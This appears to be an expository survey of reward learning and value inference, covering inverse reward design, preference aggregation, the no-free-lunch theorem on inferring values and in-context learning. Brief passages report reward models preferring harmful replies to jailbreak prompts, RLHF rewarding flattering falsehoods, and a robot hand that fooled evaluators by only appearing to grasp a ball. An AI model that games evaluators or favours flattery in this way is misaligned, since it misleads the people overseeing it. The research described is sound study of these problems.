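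The worst case depends on which behaviour is scored as zero, though. If rewards are measured relative to the direct route, that route always scores 0 and the detour scores +5, −5 or −15, so the same planner would now choose the lava. Rewards are meaningful only relative to each other, so a cautious planner needs a sensible reference point. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring against the average features of the robot's behaviour in training, which makes familiar behaviour the default.

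"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in a simulated grid world. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. A robot that used inverse reward design and risk-averse planning ran into lava less often than one that took the proxy reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and the proxy estimated the reward from 50 raw numbers per square. Both robots did much worse when the proxy used the output of a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robot had to reason from behaviour planned using the classifier's labels, which made its inference harder because those labels are not a weighted sum of the raw numbers.

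Another version of the test resembles the problem of preference pairs in which the truthful reply is always longer. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test map, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. Alice's proxy used only one sensor, but a proxy that used the other would have worked equally well in training, so the posterior gave both the same weight. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognized. A learner that handled those preference labels in the same way would keep both truth and length as possible rules and favour replies that were truthful and long. That is safer than favouring length alone, but the learner still wouldn't have identified the latent rule.

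Because the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, it also avoids good things that Alice forgot to mention, such as a giant pot of gold. The inference can only find a reward that the prior includes. If the robot described terrain by its colour values, for example, probably no weighted sum of them would express what Alice wants. The method also assumes a model of Alice's mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that her behaviour alone cannot confirm that model.

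### A separate reward for each case

Alice had to write one reward function that worked in all her training environments. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let designers write a different one for each environment, which is much closer to labelling case by case. The rewards may contradict each other. The learner treats each as separate evidence about a common true reward θ:

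P(θ | all proxies) ∝ P(θ) · Π P(θ̃ᵢ | θ, Mᵢ)

The product has one factor for each environment Mᵢ and the proxy θ̃ᵢ written for it. Given five such pairs, the posterior also gives an answer for a sixth environment, because only some candidates for the true reward can explain all five proxies. Taking each proxy literally would give only a five-row lookup table, with no entry for the sixth environment.

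In the first of two user studies, 30 people set sliders to guide a simulated robot through five grid maps. In the second, 60 people did the same for a robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. Every participant designed both a single reward for all the environments and a separate reward for each one. Averaged over the two studies, designing separate rewards took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret on new environments, where regret is the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. People also found separate rewards easier to design, rating the method 5.49 for ease of use in the grid study, against 2.35 for designing a single reward.

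Part of this gain could have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from splitting up the task. Ratner and colleagues checked by applying the same inference to the joint rewards. This helped, but separate rewards still did significantly better.

In further studies with more varied sets of maps, writing separate rewards reduced time by 25.7% and regret by 43.6%, less than before. Separate rewards helped most when each map contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. When every map contained all five, the two methods did about equally well, since each map was then as hard as the whole problem. Regret also tended to be lower when few rewards could produce the right route on a map. Writing a reward for such a map takes longer, but a reward that works there provides more information. Similarly, a preference label that almost any rule would explain should be easy to give but provide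 the learner with little information.

Ratner and colleagues showed participants the correct route, computed from a hidden reward function, and asked them to reproduce it. The participants did not have to decide what they wanted, and the hidden function guaranteed that a compact rule existed. The method also assumes that a single θ lies behind all the proxies. Its success here is therefore evidence that it can recover a rule, but not that people's own case-by-case judgements follow one.

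### Choosing which cases to ask about

Better inference cannot make up for training cases that don't distinguish the candidate rules. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) lets the learner choose its questions. In the paper's example, Alice is building an assistant that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the $7 nonstop flight, without noticing that she left out her preference against overnight flights. Standard inverse reward design learns only that the nonstop flight is best. The active version asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither but prefers the second, which reveals the missing preference.

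The learner picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H[answer] − E( H[answer | true reward] )

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term favours questions whose answers the learner cannot predict. The second subtracts the unpredictability that would remain if the learner knew the true reward, so the learner avoids cases where Alice would answer more or less at random. Together, the two terms make the learner search automatically for diagnostic cases.

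Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers, on a flight-shopping task and a navigation task. Small questions did better than full inverse reward design after as few as five answers, even when chosen at random, because they compare options that are not the best. Choosing questions by information gain improved the results further. In one test the true reward depended on interactions between features, but the learner considered only weighted sums, so the true reward was not among its hypotheses. The questions narrowed those hypotheses efficiently, and the learner became confident but still performed badly in new environments.

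Questions about the training environment cannot reveal anything about a feature absent from it, so the learner would still not know how Alice wants it to treat lava. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the learner propose new environments instead, chosen by the same kind of information gain. The designer then revises the reward or writes a separate one for the new environment. In a simplified driving task, where a car has to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and obstacles, the proposals tended to be edge cases in which the current reward failed. The car's behaviour in held-out environments improved faster than when the designer revised the reward without such help. The learner still chooses from a supplied pool of environments, so it can propose one with lava only if the pool contains one.

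### Labellers who differ in unrecorded ways

All these methods assume that one set of values lies behind the labels. Preference datasets usually combine the judgements of many people and don't record who made each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity, instructions or mood.

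Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers the reply's usefulness by 1 point for the 80% of users who are well off and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. Mentioning it then raises average usefulness by 3.2 points. But a label records only which reply a person preferred, not how much it mattered to them. Since 80% of the labels favor the reply that leaves out the grant, a Bradley-Terry reward model scores the reply that mentions it about 1.4 points lower.

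With more than two replies, the result is not simply the majority's preference either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the data include every pair equally often and are plentiful, the reward model ranks replies by their Borda count:

BC(a) = (1/|A|) · Σ P(a preferred to b), summed over all other replies b

|A| is the number of replies. The Borda count is a voting rule, and it has some odd properties. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, which adds up to 1.2. B beats A 40% of the time and C always, which adds up to 1.4. The reward model therefore puts B first, although most labellers prefer A to B. If nobody had included C in the comparisons, A would have come first. The rule a reward model learns can thus depend on which other replies happened to be in the dataset.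 Labellers who understand this also have a reason to misreport their preferences.

Hidden context can be harmless. If it adds the same kind of random variation to every reply, as inattention might, the reward model ranks replies by their average usefulness under mild conditions. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee this ranking in general, even with unlimited comparisons, because different sets of usefulness values can produce identical labels.

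A learner can still detect that the labels depend on information it lacks. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. They used a public dataset in which half of the labels mark the more helpful reply and half the more harmless one, without telling the models which was which. The statistic r² measures how much of the variation in scores comes from the replies themselves. It was 0.89 for a model trained on only the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for one trained on only the harmlessness labels, and 0.53 for one trained on both.

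The mixture also made reward models more likely to score harmful replies above safe ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the models on pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels scored the harmful reply higher in 25.1% of cases. A model trained only on harmlessness labels did so in 3.7% of cases, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. One of the models that predict a range of scores rated the harmful reply higher in 32.1% of cases when replies were compared by their average scores. When they were compared by the low end of the range, that fell to 13.4%, and the model was no less accurate on helpfulness. The same cautious strategy kept Alice's robot out of the lava. It works here because the two sets of labels disagree about replies that are helpful but harmful.

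### Data that no single score explains

No set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces the percentages in the three-reply example. The best fit scores B about 0.3 points above A, which predicts that 57% of labellers prefer B to A, when 40% actually do.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that training in such cases finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, with more weight on pairs that occur more often in the data. A simulation with 131,072 comparisons confirmed this. The learned probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the data fit the model and 6.6 points when they did not, although the scores had converged equally well towards the closest fit. More data of the same kind brings a learner closer to that fit, but its probabilities may still differ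 from the real ones.

They also give a condition under which the model is right. If the process that produces the data draws the preferred and the rejected reply to a request independently, from two separate distributions p₊ and p₋, then Bradley-Terry scores fit exactly, and the score of a reply y to a request x is

r(x, y) = log( p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) )

The score measures how much more typical a reply is of the preferred group than of the rejected group. If long replies are more common in the preferred group, length raises the score, even if nobody chose a reply for its length. So even perfectly recovered scores summarize the choices but don't show the reasons for them. The condition that the two replies are independent clearly fails when someone produces the preferred reply by editing the rejected one.

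The choice of pairs matters in practice too. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on general requests from one of the four. The model trained on that dataset was right 82.2% of the time. Models trained on two safety-focused datasets reached only 74–75%, even though they gave replies widely separated scores. The comparisons in their training data had little to do with those in the test.

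### Choices forced on undecided people

Most labelling tasks require an answer even from people who are undecided. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish two ways of being undecided. A person may have strong reasons on both sides, as when choosing between saving a thousand strangers and saving their own mother, or no reason on either side, as when choosing between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag. They also examined interviews in which 20 people each decided who should receive a kidney in three cases. Eighteen showed signs of indecision in at least one case, such as going back and forth or correcting themselves.

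A forced answer hides indecision, and people may resolve it in ways the learner doesn't expect. Flanigan and Si simulated people who weigh five features and, when undecided, flip a coin, follow their most important decisive feature, or favour the candidate most like themselves. The learner assumed ordinary Bradley-Terry noise. Its estimates of the weights were off by 14–24% of the maximum possible error. Its decisions were nearly as good as the correct ones on average, losing between 0.5% and 2.6% of the available value, but in the worst case they lost between 17% and 39%. The learned rule therefore usually agrees with the person's but occasionally departs from it badly, which would be hard to detect with a held-out test on typical cases.

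Letting people say they are undecided avoids the problem and speeds up learning, because an undecided answer shows that the considerations on the two sides are either nearly balanced or weak. In simulations with a moderate amount of indecision, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014, on a scale where the maximum is 2. With forced answers it was 0.16, even when the simulated people answered exactly as the learner assumed. Discarding the undecided cases gave an error of 0.34, because those cases are not a random sample. Real people might say they are undecided to avoid thinking, which the simulated people never did.

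Case-by-case labels give no evidence of some compact rules. Suppose a person wants a scarce resource to go equally often to two groups, A and B, and there are two cases to decide. The person cannot decide one case alone, because the right choice depends on who gets the resource in the other. If the person has to answer anyway and gives equal weight to both possible outcomes of the other case, the answers favour neither group. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of such comparisons can then reveal how much the person values equal shares.

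The problem is worse if the person wants A to get just over half. Their answers then lean towards A in each case, and a learner that treats the cases separately concludes that A should get everything, which is close to the worst possible outcome by the person's own standard. The person could state this rule in one short sentence, so Flanigan and Si propose asking people for such priorities directly and using comparisons to find out how much each one matters.

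## The no-free-lunch result for inferring preferences

Any method that infers values from choices needs a model of how people make mistakes, and both the Bradley-Terry model and inverse reward design assume one. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that if the learner has no such model and must infer a person's values and mistakes together, the person's behaviour is compatible with any values. They also proved that a preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem.

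### Values and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two parts. The reward function R represents what the person values, and gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, which is a complete list of what the person would do in each situation. The person's skill, biases and forgetfulness all belong to the planner. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if

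p(R) = π

For the labeller of the 1,000 pairs, a situation is a pair of replies and an action is picking one of them. The policy specifies which reply the labeller would pick, mistakes included, for every pair they could see. In the intended explanation, R favours the truthful reply, and p picks the reply R favours except for mistakes in 5% of pairs.

Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. The labels are therefore compatible with a labeller who values truth, one who values length but picks the shorter reply by mistake in 14% of pairs, and one who values spelling errors but is very bad at finding them.

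An AI system that doesn't know which reward function is right might look for a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. A theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which concerns agents whose reward readings may be wrong in arbitrary ways, limits how well this can work. The regret of a policy is the value it loses compared with the best policy for the true reward:

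Reg(π, R) = (value of the best policy under R) − (value of π under R)

For any policy π,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over R and π′ of Reg(π′, R)

Suppose the system has to show a user one of two replies. If it always shows reply A, but A is worth −1 and B is worth +1, its regret is 2, the maximum. If it tosses a coin instead, its expected regret is at most 1, whichever reply is better. No policy can guarantee less, because the system has no evidence that favours either reply.

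### Five explanations of the same labels

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a simplicity prior does not rule out a planner that ignores all values, even though such a planner looks contrived. They construct three "degenerate" pairs of planner and values that fit any policy and are very short to describe.

- The indifferent planner outputs π whatever the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere.
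- The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.
- The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.

Any pair can also be negated. If a planner p and a reward R explain the behaviour, then so do the reward −R and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. Applied to the labeller, these constructions give very different accounts of the same choices:

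| Explanation | What the labeller values | The 950 truthful choices | The 50 false choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended pair | Truth | Correct | Mistakes |
| Indifferent planner | Nothing | Neither | Neither |
| Greedy planner | Whichever reply the labeller picks | Correct | Correct |
| Anti-greedy planner | Whichever reply the labeller rejects | Mistakes | Mistakes |
| Negated intended pair | Falsehood | Mistakes | Correct |

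All five predict the same labels, but they would lead an AI system to act very differently. A system that maximized the reward in the last row would write falsehoods, because that row describes a labeller who wants falsehoods but is very bad at choosing them.

With the greedy pair, every label is correct by definition, because picking a reply is what makes it valuable. A lookup table is in effect the greedy pair restricted to the training cases, because it reproduces the fifty slips along with the other labels.

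### Why simplicity does not decide between them

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. Anyone who has a compatible pair can compute the policy by applying p to R, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. In the other direction, a few extra instructions turn a program for π into any of the degenerate pairs. One such instruction is "ignore the reward and run π". It follows that

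K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(any compatible pair) + c

where c is the length of those extra instructions. This is Proposition 7. It needs a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which those instructions are short. Proposition 8 is that a pair and its negation also differ in complexity by at most c.

In the earlier bit counts, the labels took 406 bits, with 120 for the truth rule and 286 for the exceptions. The intended explanation assigns the 120 bits to the labeller's values and the 286 to the planner. The greedy explanation puts all 406 bits into the reward function and adds a few for the instruction to pick the maximum, while the indifferent one puts all 406 into the planner. All three explanations contain the truth rule, because it is part of the shortest way to produce the labels, and they differ only in which bits they count as describing values.

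Most people would draw that line in the same place for random slips. But suppose the labeller picks a false reply whenever it is flattering, and that this habit takes 40 bits to describe. The description is the same length whether the habit reflects a second thing the labeller values or a weakness the labeller would like to be rid of.

Two explanations of "comparable complexity" can still differ greatly in probability. Ten bits is a tiny difference next to the complexity of a person, but under a simplicity prior it changes the odds by a factor of about a thousand. Proposition 8 therefore limits how strongly the prior can favour a set of values over its negative, or the reverse, but doesn't show that the two are equally probable. Which one the prior favours may depend on the language used to describe them. Engineers need no more words to describe a controller as minimizing a cost than as maximizing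 a reward. More observations can't change the odds, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length seems to penalize the greedy pair, which has to run the policy once for every available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a shortcut that removes most of the extra running time. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy pair. Even if the planner and the reward must be about equally complex, a degenerate explanation can qualify by using the indifferent pair for some situations and the greedy pair for the rest.

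### Whether the reasonable explanation is more complex

Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the explanation people would endorse is longer than the degenerate ones. They call this a conjecture (Conjecture 9) and argue for it informally, because they have no formal definition of a "reasonable" pair, meaning one that matches human judgements about when people are being irrational. A formal definition would probably solve the original problem.

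Their main argument is that those judgements contain a lot of detail. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A reasonable planner has to include the size of this effect, which seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine, and do the same for every other bias. The degenerate pairs need no such detail. The indifferent and greedy pairs imply that the person never makes a mistake, and the anti-greedy pair implies that every action is a mistake.

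Judgements of rationality also vary with who makes them. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviours in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If several reasonable explanations fit the same behaviour, specifying one takes extra bits of information. Armstrong and Mindermann add that nobody has found a simple way to derive values from behaviour despite centuries of trying, though they accept that this isn't proof.

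These arguments may not support the conjecture, which compares the reasonable pair with the shortest program for the person's behaviour. That program may be just as complex as the reasonable pair. If human brains combine something like values with something like a planner, the shortest program may have the same two parts. The degenerate pairs would then contain the reasonable pair and be slightly longer, as in the labeller's example. A long history of failed attempts is also weak evidence, since physicists are still looking for a complete set of laws and few people conclude that no simple set exists.

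The argument about extra information is stronger. A reasonable pair determines both what the person does and how far each action falls short of the person's values. Unless a short program can compute those shortfalls from the behaviour, the pair needs a longer description than the behaviour alone. Nobody has found such a program or shown that none exists. Even if the conjecture is false and the reasonable pair is among the simplest, Proposition 8 implies that the pair's negation is nearly as simple.

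### Predicting labels and correcting them

The theorems assume that the learner already knows the person's full policy, so it can predict every future choice, including mistakes, and more observation wouldn't help. The result therefore doesn't limit how well a learner can predict labels or whether it can find a compact pattern in them. For example, a reward model could learn that a labeller picks the truthful reply in 95% of pairs, and predict new labels as well as anyone could, but it couldn't tell from the labels alone whether the other 5% are mistakes.

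The alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed a similar problem in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. Given unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, the task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version because it removes all the practical obstacles, but he considers it far from solved.

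The difficulty matters most when an AI system is supposed to do better than the people it learns from. Even a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets the system imitate that person, mistakes included. To do better, the system needs to know which behaviour is a mistake, so Christiano considers modelling errors the main part of the problem. In narrow tasks such as driving, people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is good enough. Christiano doubts that such a model will work for designing a city or running a company.

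RLHF already goes beyond prediction, because it trains a language model to produce the replies that score highest. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to model labellers' errors. If a labeller picks truthful replies 95% of the time, the formula attributes those choices to the labeller's values and the other 5% to noise, which is sensible if inattention caused them. But the formula also treats a consistent preference for flattering falsehoods as a value, even if the labeller would be embarrassed to learn of it.

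### What labels reveal if the error model is right

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data when the learner knows the planner. If several remain, the reward is only partially identifiable. This ambiguity is harmless when all the remaining reward functions give the same result in the intended use, such as the same optimal behaviour.

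Comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise are very informative. If people compare every possible fragment of behaviour, the comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur. If they compare only complete episodes, some ambiguity remains about how the reward is spread over the steps, but it does not change which behaviour is best. Comparisons without errors reveal less because they give only the order of the options, while the error rate in noisy comparisons also shows how far apart the options are.

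This advantage depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form. The reward model that learned the truth rule scored truthful replies about 2.9 points above false ones because the labeller mislabelled 5% of pairs. If the labeller mislabelled only 2.5%, the gap would grow to about 3.7, as if truth had become more important. If the labeller is equally inattentive on all pairs, the model learns the same gap for a harmless error about a film as for a dangerous one about a drug dose. Skalse and colleagues warn that real people are unlikely to fit the assumed noise perfectly, and leave the effects of a wrong error model to later work.

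*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes handling the ambiguity by choosing the strategy that performs best under the worst reward function that still fits the data. This works well when the data have already ruled out most candidates. Under Theorem 1 they rule out none, so the worst case is as bad as it could be and the best available strategy resembles the coin toss. The learner needs some assumption about mistakes for this method to help.

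### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumption" for a belief about a person's values or rationality that an observer cannot get from behaviour alone. Examples are "people are at least roughly rational" and "anchoring is a bias". People constantly judge when others are acting against their own interests, and they often agree with each other. Since the theorem also applies to human observers, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share many normative assumptions.

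They illustrate the problem with a poker player who holds a full house. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but her opponent has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning hand, and call in order to lose and flatter him. The two explanations give her exactly opposite rewards.

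Knowing how she made the decision would help. If she estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called because it was above 50%, she was after the money. The theorems treat a person as a black box, so they do not rule out learning values from the process behind the choices. But an observer still has to know what the parts of that process represent, such as which brain signal represents the chance of winning. Armstrong and Mindermann expect this to be difficult with a human brain.

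### Learning a person's mistakes from data

Another reply is to learn the planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. A system that assumed the student cares too much about short-term pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

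Shah and colleagues simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving around small grid worlds in search of rewards. Some were short-sighted, some were overconfident and some gave in to nearby temptations, and half of them also made random errors. A neural network modeled the demonstrator's planning. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar worlds, but this alone is not enough, because a planner that minimizes the negated reward also behaves consistently. They therefore added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the learner was given the true reward for 7,000 of the 8,000 worlds. In the other, it was given no rewards but started from a planner trained to be optimal and adjusted it to fit the demonstrator.

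| Method | Reward earned by acting on the inferred values, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the demonstrator is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

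The last row nearly demonstrates the theorem. For an optimal demonstrator, the method that started from an optimal planner predicted 63.6% of actions in new worlds. The method without that start predicted 72.4%, even though the values it inferred were nearly worthless. It also scored the same for all twelve demonstrators, as one would expect if its planner had learned to ignore the reward, like the indifferent planner.

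Learning the planner also lowered the reward. When the demonstrator was optimal, the neural network led to about 87% of the maximum reward, even with some rewards known, whereas an exact planning algorithm led to 98.1%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the approach would need better learned planners to be practical.

For preference labels, the equivalent of known rewards would be a set of pairs where we already have the labeller's considered view. Comparing quick labels with those views would show how often the labeller makes mistakes and whether flattery is a cause. The normative assumption that the considered view is the right one would then enter through the data.

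In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tried joint inference on language models whose instructions were known. They used 24 profiles to tell the models how much to care about their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment, then had them play three games about shared resources. The fitted model allowed for short-sighted planning, repeated actions and random lapses. It predicted new choices better than a model that assumed optimal planning, and the inferred preferences broadly matched the instructions. That match is more relevant here than the better predictions, because Shah and colleagues' method also predicted better even though the values it inferred were worthless. But the researchers chose the list of possible mistakes in advance, which is itself a strong assumption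 about the planner.

Some mistakes come from false beliefs. In an early RLHF experiment, people gave positive feedback to a simulated robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose applying such feedback to what the evaluator believed had happened. Similarly, if a labeller picks a false reply because it seems true, the label is evidence that the labeller values truth. In their model,

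feedback = Σ (believed strength of feature) × (value of feature), summed over all features

Suppose the features are truth and confidence, and the labeller believes every confident reply and no hesitant one. The two features then always appear together in the labeller's beliefs, so the learner can infer only the sum of their values from the feedback. If the labeller also believes some hesitant replies, the learner can infer each value separately. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the labeller's beliefs cover enough combinations of features. The proof assumes that the learner knows everything about how the labeller forms beliefs and gives feedback, except for the values themselves.

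### Assumptions learned from human text

Language models may already have learned many of the needed assumptions from text, since people constantly write about motives, regrets and mistakes. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that small classes influenced the choice and that the alphabetical order of the names did not. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model treats both differences as equally plausible causes.

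Wojtowicz and colleagues asked a language model to write reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, grouped the reasons into ten dimensions such as privacy or emotional depth, and fitted people's choices using only those dimensions. In preregistered experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, these dimensions predicted new choices better than random ones did. Participants also read what the model had inferred from each choice and could correct it. These corrections could improve the predictions further, and they gave the learner information that is not in the choices, as the theorem requires. But the method mainly addresses which features people care about, and does much less to settle whether caring about a feature is a value or a bias.

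*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model in place of a hand-written planner. The model proposes preferences a person might have and estimates how likely each action would be under each preference. Bayes' rule then combines these estimates. The quality of the result depends on how realistically the language model represents human behavior.

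Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested this on models including GPT-4o and Llama 3. The models predicted human decisions poorly because they expected people to choose more rationally than they do. When the models had to infer what someone wanted from a choice, their conclusions correlated very highly with those of human observers, who also tend to assume that others are rational. Models therefore do seem to learn from text the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, including their flaws. A learner that expects too few mistakes will too often interpret a mistake as a sign of what the person values, which moves it towards the greedy pair.

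Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, had already considered whether text could fill the gap. Text is also behaviour, so a learner with no normative assumptions could predict the words of a psychology paper without using them to identify anyone's biases. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences would let the learner use everything else people have written on the subject. In the pessimistic one, biases and preferences are too entangled for this to work. Anchoring, for instance, resembles a taste more than it resembles racial bias or hindsight bias, so a learner might classify familiar examples correctly but misclassify new ones. A more intelligent learner would have the same problem, because the categories would be poorly defined.

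The results with language models favour the optimistic scenario for everyday choices, where people largely agree on what counts as a mistake. They provide little evidence about cases like the Allais paradox, where people disagree and the training text contains both answers.

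## Inferring a rule from examples in a prompt

A language model can also learn from labelled cases without training on them, which is called in-context learning. The prompt contains a few cases with their labels, followed by a case without one, and the model supplies the missing label. The model's weights stay fixed, so it starts from the assumptions it picked up in training, and the labels in the prompt are its only new evidence.

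### Inferring the task or copying an example

On one account, in-context learning is Bayesian inference over possible tasks. The training text contains many kinds of task, and to predict the next word well a model has to work out which one it is looking at. *Everything Is Prediction*, which presents machine learning as Bayesian inference, gives a formula that for labels amounts to

P(next label | prompt) = Σ P(next label | z) · P(z | prompt), summed over every possible task z

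On the other account, the model finds the example in the prompt that most resembles the new case and copies its label. Language models contain circuits suited to this, called induction heads, which find earlier text similar to the current text and repeat what followed it.

The two accounts predict different answers to the last line of this prompt:

| Question | First reply | Second reply | Better reply |
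|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Sydney | First |
| How many legs does a spider have? | Six | Eight | Second |
| What is the capital of Canada? | Ottawa | Toronto | First |
| How many legs does an ant have? | Four | Six | Second |
| What is the capital of Turkey? | Istanbul | Ankara | ? |

A model that infers the rule "prefer the truthful reply" answers "second", while one that copies from the most similar examples answers "first", because those examples are the two questions about capitals, both labelled "first".

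Suppose the only two possible tasks are "pick the truthful reply" and "always pick the first reply", with equal prior weight, and that under either task each label has a 5% chance of departing from the rule. The truth rule fits all four labels and the position rule fits two. Each label that the position rule gets wrong multiplies the odds against it by 19, so after four labels the odds favor the truth rule by 361 to 1. But the rule "first for capitals, second for legs" also fits all four labels, and it gives the same answer as copying. Only the prior can separate it from the truth rule. The labels also fit a preference for less famous cities and larger numbers, which would pick Ankara just as the truth rule does.

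Language models only partly fit the Bayesian account. The order of independent examples carries no information, so it should not affect the answer, but *Everything Is Prediction* notes that it does affect the models' predictions.

### Rule-based and exemplar-based answers

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment to separate the two accounts, reported in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*. They showed a model cases with two features, giving AX and AW one label and BW another. The first feature alone predicts the label, so a model that follows the shortest rule gives the new combination BX the same label as BW. A model that compares whole cases picks each label half the time, because BX is equally similar to AX and BW. The researchers also included a third label in the prompts to distinguish this even split from random guessing.

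Small networks trained from scratch on artificial data split their answers evenly, as the copying account predicts, although the same kind of network followed the rule when it had learned the cases during training rather than from the prompt. Their training had favoured neither copying nor using the rule. When Chan and colleagues instead trained a network on prompts that could only be solved with the rule, it used the rule on new prompts.

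They then gave a similar test to a language model with 70 billion parameters, using words for colours and shapes and made-up words as labels. It tended to rely on colour even when colour and shape were equally informative, so they measured how much more it used a feature when that feature predicted the label. The model shifted towards the predictive feature whether that was colour or shape, which is partly rule-based behaviour. A model with 7 billion parameters shifted less, and one with 1 billion hardly at all. Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language is full of rule-like structure, which only larger models learn and use.

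### How many tasks a model has seen

A model can also recognize a rule it learned in training instead of inferring a new one from the prompt. For example, a model trained on the choices of 50 people might be given a few choices by someone new. It could work out what that person values, or it could find which of the 50 they most resemble.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues studied this choice with simple arithmetic tasks in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). Each task was a hidden list w of eight weights. A prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with eight numbers x and a result y = w·x plus noise. The network had to predict the result for the next x. If x listed the features of a reply and w listed how much a person cares about each one, a task would be one person's criterion.

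The network trained on a fixed set of tasks. The best strategy for those tasks alone is to store them all and average them according to how well each fits the prompt:

weight of stored task i ∝ exp( −Σ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ² ), summed over the examples j in the prompt

Here σ² is the size of the noise. The best strategy for new tasks is ridge regression, a standard method that estimates w directly from the examples.

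With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved as if it had stored them, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression, and Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more training examples per task made the network rely more on stored tasks, while above it they brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though storing the tasks would have given a lower training error. Larger networks needed more tasks to cross the threshold.

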